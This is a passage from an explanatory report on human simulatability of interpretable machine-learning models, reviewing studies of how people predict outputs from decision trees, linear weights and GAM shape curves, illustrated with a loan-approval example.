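A simple model of error shows why the count might matter anyway. Suppose a person gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, and that a mistake at any step reduces the final answer to a coin toss. After n steps, the chance of having made no mistake is qⁿ, which takes the place of k, so

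s = ½ + ½ × qⁿ

| Steps | Chance of no mistake, with q = 0.98 | Expected simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

Someone who makes one mistake in fifty steps would do well on the short path through the tree but little better than guessing on a calculation of 100 steps. If q, the chance of getting each step right, rose from 0.98 to 0.99, the chance of completing all 100 steps without a mistake would rise from 0.13 to 0.37. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody measured q.

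The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because many slips don't change the output. In the loan network, a clerk who drops the minus sign in front of the years in unit B gets a score of −2.5 instead of −0.58, but the output is still "refuse". Dropping the minus sign in front of the debt in unit A, however, gives 5.82 and changes the output to "approve".

### Slips and misunderstandings

Before collecting data, Slack and colleagues registered predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the number of operations increased. People did take longer with more operations for all three types of model, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as operations increased for trees, but there was no clear trend for logistic regression or networks.

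The experiment had little chance of showing an effect of operation count within logistic regressions or within neural networks. The number of operations in a tree depends on the path taken, so a single tree can require both short and long calculations. Logistic regressions and networks use the same operations for every input, so each had only one count per dataset. Every network also needed more operations than any of the logistic regressions. When people did worse with a network, the cause could have been the longer calculation or something else about networks, and these data cannot separate the two. Slack and colleagues found that people consistently failed on the largest networks, and suggest that people may be unable to work through models of more than 100 operations, but the study included no tree or logistic regression of that length.

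Comparing the two arithmetic models gives evidence against a single error rate per step. The network requires at least 3.6 times as many multiplications as logistic regression on the same data. Since 27% of people managed logistic regression, only about 1% (0.27 to the power of 3.6) would manage the network if every multiplication carried the same risk of error, but about 20% did. Most of the difficulty seems to lie in understanding the worksheet, and those who understood it could usually keep going for several more pages.

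Decision trees seem different because hardly anyone needs training to follow a flow chart. Slips along the path could therefore account for more of the mistakes, which would explain why length mattered for trees. This is an interpretation of the totals, and testing it would require seeing at which step each person went wrong.

A better test of length keeps the type of model fixed. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) did this in preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. An early version of that work, on models that predict housing prices, found that people had more trouble predicting the output of models with more features. Length therefore seems to matter for linear models too, at least when people have to predict a price instead of a yes or no.

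### Complexity in decision sets

"Length" can mean several things even within one type of model. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) separated some of these meanings using decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. Some of the same researchers worked on the 2018 search for trees whose output people can predict quickly.

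The rules described the tastes of imaginary aliens in one version and their medical treatment in another, so that prior knowledge was useless. A typical rule might map "rainy and grumpy" to "dairy or vegetables". People had to choose a meal or medicine that fitted the rules, check a suggested one, or decide whether the verdict on a suggestion would change if one observation about the alien changed. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and varied three kinds of complexity:

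- **Size:** 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output.
- **New concepts:** 1, 3 or 5 intermediate ideas, each a combination of observations. Some sets gave the idea a name and defined it on a separate line, while others wrote the combination out inside the rules.
- **Repetition:** the alien's observations appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

New concepts slowed people down most, by about six seconds each. An extra rule added about one second and an extra output term about two. Going from one concept to five therefore added some 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added eight or nine. Repetition had no significant effect. Lage and colleagues write that the effect of size was significant only in the recipe version, but the p-values in their table suggest it was significant only in the medical version.

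People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when concepts were named than when they were written out, although naming them made the rules shorter. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that definitions on separate lines make the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones. A count of operations would not reflect this delay, because looking up a definition adds very little calculation.

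None of the three kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report of the same experiments, attributes this to the instructions, which told people to put accuracy first and speed second. People given a harder set of rules could take longer over it. These results partly support the 2018 search's use of response time alone to score trees, since difficulty can slow careful people down without causing more errors.

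The selection of participants probably also contributed. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions. Slack and colleagues screened people with one arithmetic question and a question about effort, so their results include many who never understood the task. Average accuracy in the worksheet experiment is therefore too low to use as a forecast for trained staff, and the decision-set results are too optimistic for members of the public reading a model for the first time.

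The type of question affected accuracy more than the complexity of the rules did. In the experiments on size, the odds of answering correctly about a changed observation were about a quarter of the odds on the basic prediction task in the medical version, and less than a fifth in the recipe version. To answer such a question, a person has to work out the result before and after the change and compare the two, which roughly doubles the steps. Slack and colleagues' participants had already done half of this work when they reached the changed input, which may be why they did equally well on both tasks with the tree.

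### Shorter paths under time pressure

The worksheet and decision-set experiments both date from 2019. Among newer studies with human participants, *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares trees with linear weights. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing path length on its own. Its 186 participants, almost none with military experience, each received one of three models for deciding whether a vehicle approaching a checkpoint was hostile. All three models used the same yes/no features (several occupants, slowing down, other signs of threat) and gave the same output for any given vehicle.

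One group learned a short tree that can stop after any question, another a full tree that always uses all three questions, and the last a table listing the risk for each of the eight combinations of answers. After studying for three minutes, people classified vehicles in video clips. They had 17 to 28 seconds before each vehicle arrived and received feedback every time. They continued until they had classified every combination correctly five times in a row.

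| | Short tree | Full tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Median trials needed (minimum 40) | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Mean accuracy when recalling the model later | 98% | 91% | 82% |

People made significantly fewer mistakes with the short tree than with either alternative. The article's abstract describes all the effects as large, but by the classification Keller and colleagues use in their results, the differences in error rate are small or small to medium. Recall differed more. When people were asked unexpectedly to reproduce their model 12 to 15 minutes later, 94% of the short-tree group did so perfectly, compared with 48% of the table group.

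If all eight combinations are equally common, the short tree takes 1.75 questions on average and the full tree takes three. Under the step-by-step error model, the 12.6% error rate on the full tree implies that people get each question right about 91% of the time, which predicts 7.7% errors on the short tree. The actual rate was 10.1%. However, the running text of the article gives different averages (9% for the short tree and 14% for the full one), and with those the model predicts 8.6%, close to the reported 9%. Shorter paths clearly help, but these data don't show whether mistakes accumulate as the formula assumes. The clips also complicate the comparison, because the number of occupants, the first question in both trees, often became visible only when the vehicle was near.

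### The same task for language models

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares many more types of model than any of these experiments, with a language model in place of the person. The language model reads a printed description of a fitted model and answers questions about it, such as what the output is for a given input or which input would produce a given output. The data are artificial, so the language model can't use knowledge of the subject, as the simulators that Poché and colleagues examined could. On 157 questions, it answered 69% correctly for ordinary linear regression, 66% for a small tree, 49% for a GAM built from boosted trees, and 17% for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables.

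The language model did about as well with a linear equation as with a tree, unlike the participants in the worksheet experiment, presumably because multiplying by a weight is easier for it than for them. TabPFN scored low because a printed summary of it leaves out most of what determines its output. That doesn't explain the low scores on the network worksheets, where Slack and colleagues gave people every weight of a tiny network.

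Guessing also affected these scores. When Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a newer language model, the scores for the GAM and TabPFN dropped to almost zero. The newer model often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, while the older one answered anyway and was sometimes right by chance. Scores from the two language models still ranked the tested models similarly overall, with a correlation of 0.83. Singh and colleagues designed the test to find models that software agents can read, and they leave open how well it predicts what people can do.

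## Following rules and weighing factors

The worksheets in Slack and colleagues' experiment specified which numbers to multiply and in what order. Someone who sees only a tree or a list of weights has to choose a method, and different methods lead to different mistakes. To study how people choose, three researchers at the National University of Singapore first asked 24 students, for *Rules or Weights?*, to think aloud while predicting a neural network's output and then trying to change it. The students were helped by a summary of the network, either a small tree or a table of linear weights.

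### Tracing a path and adding up factors

Students using the tree started at the top, compared the feature there with its threshold and followed the branch to the next question. When the researchers hid the tree, students rebuilt it from memory one question at a time, and some made mistakes. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the tree's threshold was 0.72, and another sometimes couldn't remember which feature came next.

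A misremembered threshold does limited damage. If a clerk remembers the loan tree's debt threshold as $18,000 instead of $15,000, only applicants with debts between the two amounts take the wrong branch. The clerk would approve the applicant who owes $16,000, who should be refused under the correct threshold. Forgetting which feature to check next does more damage because it affects every applicant who reaches that step.

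One of the two ways students used the weights was approximate arithmetic. They multiplied each value by its weight, ignored the small results and checked whether the rest added up to more or less than zero. In the loan example's logistic regression, income contributes 2, debt −3.2, years in the job 0.3 and the constant 0.5. A clerk who keeps only the two largest terms gets −1.2 instead of −0.4, which still means "refuse". With a debt of $13,000, the same shortcut gives −0.6 although the full total is +0.2, so the clerk refuses someone the model approves. Students also had trouble when the total was near zero, where one found the exact arithmetic too complicated to settle the answer.

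Other students skipped the multiplication. They remembered only which way each factor pushed the result and judged from a bar on the screen whether its value was high or low. The researchers call this method "feature attribution", but this report calls it "rough weighing" to avoid confusion with the explanations of the same name. Rough weighing takes practice because people have to learn from feedback how strongly each factor pushes the result. They can misjudge this if they go by the printed weights. In the loan equation, the weight on years is twice the weight on income, but for this applicant income contributes almost seven times as much as years because its values are much larger numbers.

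### Predicting the output from rules or weights

The main experiment had 340 online participants. A small neural network classified wines as good or poor, or mushrooms as edible or poisonous, from six features. It correctly classified 85.0% of the wines and 78.2% of the mushrooms in its test data. The researchers called the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

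Each participant used a tree two or three questions deep, weights for three or six features, or a mixture of trees and weights. They predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation visible and sometimes without it, and learned the right answer each time. The researchers chose the cases so that each explanation had a fidelity of 90%.

On the mushroom data, people with the tree in view predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people with the weights in view. On the wine data, people with the tree in view were correct 74.8% of the time. When people had to work from memory on the wine data, they did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). Larger explanations were not significantly harder than smaller ones.

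The explanations matched the network in only 90% of cases, so even someone who read them perfectly would have scored 90%. The formula for accuracy in use can remove this part of the error. On the mushroom data, 2 × 0.787 − 1 is 0.574. Dividing by 0.8 for the fidelity (2 × 0.9 − 1) gives 0.72, which converts back to 0.86. People seem to have read the visible tree correctly about 86% of the time on mushrooms and, by the same calculation, 81% on wine. This assumes that they relied on the tree alone, although feedback also taught them about the network directly.

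The researchers suggest that the tree led on mushrooms because the mushroom tree had two fewer endpoints than the wine tree and because the mushroom data are less linear. The lower linearity can't have given the tree an advantage in fidelity, since both explanations matched the network equally often on the cases people saw. It could still have made rough weighing less accurate, because feedback from a network that behaves nonlinearly is a poor guide to how strongly each factor affects its output.

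All these figures leave out another 300 people who failed a comprehension test. The test asked, for instance, whether a case follows a single path through the tree and whether the explanation always matches the network. Assuming the same share failed in every group, the 78.7% for the mushroom tree would have fallen to about 65% if those 300 had taken part and guessed. The published accuracies, like the decision-set results, are therefore higher than we should expect from a random member of the public.

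### Reading and recall

People using the tree lost 15 percentage points on the mushroom data and 11 on the wine data when the tree disappeared from the screen. People using weights did about as well without them.

Matthew Barnett separates these two abilities in the blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. "Decision simulatability" is close to Lipton's simulatability and means that a person can step through the model. "Theory simulatability" means that a person can study the algorithm for a few hours and then, without any access to it, operate it with a pen and blank paper, taking as long as they need.

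Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method computers use to play games by exploring many possible continuations before each move. Nobody could match it in their head, but someone who understood it could carry it out on paper, given enough time. Someone who had spent hours looking at a neural network's weights could not carry out the network's computation this way, because they could not reconstruct the weights afterwards.

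Commenters objected that a decision tree also fails the second test once it is too large to memorise. One said they could build a new tree from the data, but could also build a new network, and concluded that large trees and neural networks are both uninterpretable. Barnett agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. The commenter replied that accurate trees for complex tasks, such as classifying images, will always be large.

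*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine conditions for human understanding. Trees that could grow to 20 levels far exceeded this limit. They were also less accurate than trees limited to four levels, but they came from an early version of the training procedure that did not use pruning. The Singapore results suggest that memory can fail well below the limit, since those trees had only two or three levels.

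Numerical thresholds and too little practice may also make a tree hard to remember. Keller and colleagues' participants remembered their short checkpoint tree almost perfectly, but it had no numerical thresholds and they had practised until they made no mistakes. A lender who wants staff to memorise a tree could use few or round thresholds and train people until they can apply it reliably.

The tutorials may also have widened the gap between trees and weights. People with the tree learned from their tutorial that they didn't need to copy it down because they would see it again, so they had less reason to memorise it. People with weights learned a shortcut that works well from memory, which was to concentrate on the features that usually contribute most.

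Weights are also easier to remember if they stay the same from case to case, as they did in this experiment. In *CoAX*, the same researchers, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), tested 335 people on several kinds of explanation for individual outputs. One kind lists how much each feature contributed for or against an output, so the numbers change with each case. When people could see these lists, their answers fitted a strategy of roughly adding the contributions. Without the lists, only 32–65% of sessions still fitted that strategy, depending on the dataset. In the rest, people seemed to watch a few features and ignore the others. *Incremental XAI* (2024) presents a compromise that uses one set of weights for typical cases and a few adjustments for special ones. People remembered these better than separate explanations for each case.

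Random guessing was the best fit for the answers of 14.2% of the participants in *CoAX*, even though a comprehension test had already excluded 165 other people. Such screening therefore removes many people who would guess, but not all of them.

### CoXAM, a model of the reader

CoXAM is a computer model of a person using a tree or a set of weights, built to explain the results of the rules-and-weights experiment. It covers memory, judgement and effort.

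CoXAM stores an explanation in small pieces. A weight is one piece, while a question in a tree needs several, for its feature, its threshold and where each answer leads. Every piece has an activation, which increases with use and fades with time:

activation = ln(sum over past uses of 1/√(time since that use)) − mismatches + noise

Mismatches count the ways a piece differs from what the person is trying to recall. The person recalls the piece with the highest activation if that activation exceeds a retrieval threshold, which varies between people. A piece used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or −2.3, before any noise or mismatches. A second use 25 seconds ago raises it to −1.2.

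One plausible reason trees are harder to recall is that a person has to remember more pieces. Following a path of two questions from memory takes seven pieces: two features, two thresholds, two branches and the final output. Using three weights takes three. If each recall succeeds 95% of the time, all seven succeed 70% of the time and all three 86% of the time. A person can also practise the main weights in every case, but practises a question deep in the tree only when a case reaches it. When a tree tests the same feature twice, a person may also mix up the two questions.

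CoXAM then turns what the person has read or recalled into evidence, e, which measures how clearly the case points one way. For weights,

e = |sum of the contributions| / sum of the |contributions|

Evidence is 1 when every factor contributes in the same direction and 0 when the contributions cancel out. For the loan applicant, it is 0.4/6.0, or about 0.07, counting the constant as a contribution. Rough weighing uses the same formula with the person's uncertain estimate of each weight, which CoXAM updates after feedback. For a tree, evidence is the sum of the distances between the applicant's values and the thresholds along the path.

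Oddly, the formula for trees makes the simulated person more certain on longer paths, because each extra question can only add to the evidence. Keller and colleagues, however, found that people made more mistakes with the tree that always used all its questions. CoXAM does penalise length in other ways, because longer paths take more time to read and, when the tree is hidden, give the simulated person more chances to forget.

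The next step, a drift-diffusion model, is standard in psychology. It treats a decision as the gradual collection of noisy evidence until the person has enough to commit to an answer. Let a be the effort, meaning how much evidence the person requires, and ν the noise. Then, approximately,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ae/ν²))

decision time = (a/e) × tanh(ae/ν²)

In the first formula, the base e is the usual mathematical constant, and the e in the exponent is the evidence. P is the chance of choosing the answer that the evidence favours, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. CoXAM also includes an assumed lapse rate of 5% for slips such as pressing the wrong button. In those cases the person answers at random, so P becomes 0.95 × P + 0.025 and cannot exceed 97.5%.

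Finally, CoXAM weighs accuracy against time:

value = chance of matching the network's output − γ × total time

Total time includes one second for each item the person reads and two for each mental calculation. The opportunity cost, γ, is how much accuracy the person will give up to save a second. A small neural network, trained by trial and error on other datasets, selects a method, a level of effort and the features to consider.

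The table applies these formulas to the loan applicant and to a second person who owes only $2,000. It assumes ν = 1 and γ = 0.01, treats the weights as if they always matched the network, and leaves out the time for reading and calculation, which is the same at both levels of effort.

| Applicant's debt | Effort (a) | Chance of the right answer | Decision time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 2 | 0.56 | 4.0 s | 0.52 |
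| $16,000 | 4 | 0.62 | 15.6 s | 0.47 |
| $2,000 | 2 | 0.93 | 2.4 s | 0.91 |
| $2,000 | 4 | 0.97 | 5.3 s | 0.92 |

This simulated clerk takes more care over the easy applicant than the difficult one, because spending nearly 12 more seconds on the difficult one would raise accuracy by only six percentage points. With γ = 0.001, extra effort is worthwhile for both applicants. If real clerks behave similarly, time pressure would do the most harm in borderline cases.

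The researchers fitted CoXAM's retrieval threshold, noise and opportunity cost to each participant's predictions. CoXAM's average accuracies for the 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility then correlated at 0.91 with the human averages, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For changing the output, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. This is a weaker test than predicting the results of new people, because the researchers had fitted CoXAM to answers from the same participants.

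Individual answers were harder to reproduce. For the group given trees on the wine data, the reported fit implies that CoXAM assigned a geometric mean probability of about 0.62 to the answers people chose. Random guessing would score 0.50, and a simple model that follows the tree with occasional random errors scored 0.51. On the mushroom data, the simple model fit almost as well as CoXAM and ranked higher once the researchers penalised CoXAM's extra parameters.

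In CoXAM, simulated people who did approximate arithmetic on the wine data predicted the network no better than chance (48.1%), while those who used rough weighing reached 73.3%. On the mushroom data, arithmetic did better, at 62.7% against 52.8%. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental sums harder. If they are right, how well people use a linear model depends partly on the units it is shown in, and changing the units would be an easy way to test this.

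### Changing the output

After the predictions, participants in *Rules or Weights?* tried to change the network's output in 40 more cases. They could alter only one feature, had to change it as little as possible, and received no feedback. On the wine data, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with trees 26.8%. On the mushroom data, the groups did not differ significantly.

The students who thought aloud used several methods for this task. With a tree, they moved a value across either the threshold at the top or the one at the end of the path. The threshold at the top is easier to remember, but crossing it doesn't always change the output. Suppose a loan applicant owes $16,000, earns $40,000 and has been in the job for six years. The tree approves this person. Reducing the debt to $14,000 leads to the income question, where an income of $40,000 also results in approval.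 Reducing the years in the job to four changes the last answer on the original path, and with it the output.

When shown the weights, some students calculated the change needed to bring an applicant's total to zero. The first applicant's total is −0.4 and the weight on debt is −0.2 per $1,000, so paying off $2,000 is enough. When the weights were not shown, students could not do this calculation and instead adjusted an influential feature until the change felt large enough. With either explanation, some students simply repeated a change they had made before.

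The result on the wine data might suggest that trees are harder to use for this task, but CoXAM points to a different cause. It records whether each simulated change altered the output of the explanation, the output of the network, or both. These are its success rates on wine with the explanation in view:

| Simulated method | Changed the explanation's output | Changed the network's output |
|---|---|---|
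| Crossing a threshold in the tree | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Working backwards from the weights | 57.0% | 47.3% |
| Rough weighing in reverse | 55.8% | 50.3% |

The simulated people changed the tree's output about as often as the weights' output. Much of the tree's disadvantage appeared only when the researchers applied the same changes to the network. A fidelity of 90% on ordinary cases doesn't prevent this problem, because the smallest change that works on the tree puts a case just past the tree's threshold, and the network's output may change at a different point. The borrower who was told that paying off $1,000 would be enough had the same problem.

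If a lender used the tree itself to make decisions, only the first column would matter, and the tree would do no worse than the weights. The evidence for this comes from simulated people, in the task that CoXAM reproduced less well. An experiment that used the tree as the actual model could settle the question.

### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

A person can follow every branch correctly and still believe something false about the model. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model was a decision tree for 99 people and a logistic regression for 101, and it predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Because both models are transparent, the researchers could ensure that every explanation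 was correct.

Participants saw four explanations: the model itself, a chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the output varied with two features, and a sentence describing a change that would alter the output. For each, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two. The importance chart, for example, shows how much the model relies on BMI, but not whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk.

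When the explanation settled whether the statement was true, 85% of people judged it correctly with the map, 68% with the chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. They were much worse at noticing when an explanation did not settle it. The best result was 39%, with the sentence about a change, compared with 33% for choosing at random among the three answers. On average, participants answered "cannot infer" to 1.9 of eight questions, although it was the right answer to four.

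People shown a decision tree were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions than people shown a logistic regression, who had about 1.4 times the odds of recognising that a statement went beyond the explanation. The two groups did not differ significantly on statements that the explanation did settle. Xuan and colleagues report that people tended to assume the feature at the top of the tree was the most important.

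The loan tree shows why that can be wrong. Its first split is on debt, but it approves anyone who earns at least $30,000 and has been in their job for at least five years, whatever they owe. A clerk who tells one of these applicants that debt matters most has mistaken the order of the tree's splits for a ranking of its features by importance.

The difference between trees and logistic regression is barely statistically significant, and it may not come from the form of the model, because the tree used three features, the logistic regression used seven, and the statements were different. One of the "cannot infer" answers is also disputable. Participants who could see the whole tree had to judge whether blood pressure had the most impact on one person's result. The tree contains everything needed to calculate the effect of any change, so the right answer depends on what "most impact" means.

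People who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell, both with the model itself and with the importance chart. A lender therefore can't find these mistakes by asking staff how sure they are. Xuan and colleagues suggest showing explanations that each cover what the other leaves out, such as an importance chart beside the map, but they did not test whether this reduces the errors.

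## Reading the curves of additive models

A tree and a table of weights give the reader printed numbers, but most of a GAM's numbers are heights on a plot, which the reader has to measure. To work out one output, the reader finds the applicant's value on the horizontal axis of each shape curve, reads the height of the curve there, adds the heights and the constant, and converts the total into a probability.

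The loan applicant owes $16,000, where the debt curve is at −0.9, and the correct total of −0.5 means "refuse". If the clerk mistakenly reads the curve at $13,000, where it is at −0.15, the total becomes +0.25 and the probability 0.56, and the clerk approves the loan. Reading the curve just $2,000 too far to the left is enough to change the decision. On an axis that covers $0 to $50,000 in ten centimetres, a $2,000 error is four millimetres.

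Reading the income curve too far to the right would not change the total, because that curve is flat above this applicant's $40,000. On a straight stretch, the error in the total is the horizontal misreading times the slope of the curve, so readers need the most care where a curve is steep. They can also make mistakes in the later steps. At a debt of $14,000 the correct total is zero, which means "approve", but a clerk who forgets to add the constant of +0.1 gets −0.1 and refuses.

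### What additive models keep from linear ones

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) asks which properties of a model let people grasp how it behaves. In a linear model, each input contributes separately, and changing an input by a given amount always has the same effect, so a person who understands the model at one point understands it everywhere.

In a GAM, as in a linear model, each feature contributes separately to the score, but the slope doesn't have to be constant. Paying off $1,000 raises the score by 0.25 for every applicant who owes $16,000, whatever their income, but the effect can differ for applicants who owe other amounts. The reader therefore has to inspect the whole curve, which can have almost any shape. Trees are even harder to generalize about, since knowing how a tree behaves for one group of applicants doesn't reveal how it behaves for another.

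Räz concentrates on models that predict a quantity. When the output is a probability, a payment has the same effect on every applicant's score, but its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the score. Adding 0.25 to a score of −0.5 raises the probability by six percentage points, while adding it to a score of 3 raises it by one. Logistic regression has the same limitation.

According to Räz, interpretability declines with the number of inputs, the size of the model, and the complexity of its curves and interactions. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the argument doesn't produce a single ranking of models. Even a small tree can combine several features on one path, yet people can follow it because each step is a yes/no question. Räz analyzes what people can grasp in principle, so the argument doesn't predict how often they make mistakes.

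### Many features, interactions and correlations

Every extra feature adds a curve for the reader to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, they partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of curves, to 0.35 for three curves and 0.69 for twelve. The reader would then misread a total of −0.5 as positive, and so approve, about 7% of the time with three curves and 24% of the time with twelve. A GAM can therefore become unreliable to read even when each curve is easy.

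Some GAMs add interaction terms, which let the effect of one feature depend on another. An interaction between debt and job tenure would appear as a heatmap, on which the clerk has to find two values and judge a colour. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) note that such terms can make an additive explanation more accurate but harder to interpret, because there is no longer one curve per feature.

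Interactions also make the individual curves ambiguous. Adding 0.3 to the debt curve above $15,000 and subtracting 0.3 from the matching part of the heatmap leaves every output unchanged but makes large debts look less harmful on the curve. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) cites a model of hospital data in which the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test of kidney function, changed significantly when researchers moved single-feature effects out of the interaction terms. A doctor who looked only at that curve could draw different conclusions from two versions of the same model.

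Leaving the interactions out can hide them completely. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on an artificial formula that included the product of two features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any value of one feature, the product averages zero, so additive summaries of the network showed no visible trace of it. Similarly, if extra debt hurt applicants with short tenure as much as it helped those with long tenure, the debt curve could be flat, and a clerk would wrongly conclude that debt doesn't matter. How much accuracy the interactions add depends on the data. Adding pairwise interactions to a summary of a network cut the summary's prediction error from 0.98 to 0.60 on bike rentals, but made almost no difference on one set of credit data.

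Correlated features cause a different problem. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues doubled the recorded bike rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, then retrained the network. The temperature curve gained a bump, as expected, but so did the curve for "feeling temperature", although they had not used that feature to make the change. The effect spread across both curves because the two features have a correlation of 0.988. Someone who reads only the temperature curve will underestimate the effect of a warmer day, because both features normally rise together.

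### Kinks and perceived effort

In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) studied what makes a single curve hard to read. They fitted three types of GAM to 20 datasets, selected 144 of the resulting plots, standardized the axes and removed the context. Participants rated the mental effort each plot required on a scale from 1 to 9. The analysis covers 57 people who got full marks on a five-question test of reading line graphs and excludes another 26 who failed it.

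Of the five visual properties that Kruschel and colleagues compared, the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse, matched the ratings best. It explained 73.2% of the variance in the plots' average ratings, and 86.4% after a logarithmic transformation. The resulting formula is

perceived effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Because of the logarithm, each extra kink adds less effort than the one before. In one example, three GAMs had curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the same feature, and the formula gives efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1.

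The 86.4% applies to averages over at least 12 people, which smooth out individual differences. When participants chose the more demanding of two plots, the formula agreed with them in 75% of cases, disagreed in 16% and gave a tie in the rest.

The ratings measure how hard a plot feels, not how many mistakes people make with it. Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which more participants misread values on the curves that the formula rated as harder. But the number of kinks can't fully explain such mistakes. In the loan example, the debt curve bends at $10,000 but never changes direction, so it has no kinks and gets the lowest possible effort rating, 1.7, even though it is the curve on which a four-millimetre slip changes the decision.

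### Curves compared with trees and linear models

Tan and colleagues also tested how well people use additive explanations. They trained a neural network to predict bike rentals and summarized it separately with shape curves, trees, a linear equation and a list of rules. The 50 participants were doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine learning course, and each saw only one summary. The participants ranked the features by importance, described how rentals depend on the hour, calculated how the prediction changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 at 11 o'clock, and looked for an error in the data.

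| | Curves, 5 features | Tree, depth 4 | Curves, 2 features | Tree, depth 2 | Linear, 2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% |
| Calculated the change correctly | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% |
| Average time (minutes) | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Summary's error in predicting rentals | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.54 |

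The percentages suggest that the first two groups had 12 people each, the next two had seven each and the linear group had six. The difference between 33% and 25% is therefore one person. The gap between the two-feature curves and the small tree is much larger: one of seven calculations was correct with the curves, and all seven were correct with the tree. This is probably because the tree prints its predictions, while someone using a curve has to estimate two heights and subtract. A clerk has an easier task in one respect, because the loan decision depends only on whether the total is above or below zero.

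The curves were much better for seeing a pattern. Nine of the 12 people with five curves described the morning and late-afternoon peaks in rentals, and nobody with the larger tree did. Everyone with the linear equation said that rentals increase with the hour, which is a correct reading of the equation. Linear models are easy to grasp because their slope is constant, but a constant slope cannot show the two peaks, which were the most interesting part of the network's behaviour.

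None of the people with the larger tree ranked all five features correctly, compared with 45% of those with curves. The most common mistake was to swap the last two, possibly because the less important one appears higher in the tree. Xuan and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they assumed that the feature at the top mattered most. But Tan and colleagues based the correct ranking partly on the heights of the curves, which may have favoured the people who saw the curves. Four people with curves and one with the tree noticed the data error, which made spring look less popular than winter.

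This study comes close to comparing the three kinds of model, but its participants never worked out a complete output from the curves or the tree, and they saw the network only through summaries. It therefore provides no simulation accuracy for a GAM to compare with the 0.77 for trees and 0.60 for small networks in the worksheet experiment. If a GAM were right in 88% of cases and the tree in 85%, people would have to read the GAM correctly about 75% of the time to match the tree's accuracy in use. We don't know whether they can, and finding out would require an experiment using all three models on the same cases.

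### Data scientists and the score axis

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether data scientists could use explanation plots to find problems. They gave each of 11 people a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six used a GAM, and the other five used a boosted-tree model with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a model's output into contributions from each feature.

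The researchers had planted faults in the data. They replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One GAM user said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed that two education features contained the same information. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

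In a survey, 197 data scientists were then asked what the axes meant. For plots of a single feature, 1.9% described the score axis accurately and 7.5% were partly right. Another 43% repeated its title, and 47.6% didn't understand it. Many of them thought the score was the model's prediction or the true outcome. A loan clerk with this misunderstanding might see +0.5 on the income curve and conclude that the applicant has a 50% chance of approval, without looking at the other curves.

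These percentages combine GAM and SHAP users. On four questions about reading the plots, the GAM group was more accurate than the SHAP group and reported less mental effort. Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. Yet participants who saw the rearranged names rated the model about as ready for deployment as those who saw the correct names.

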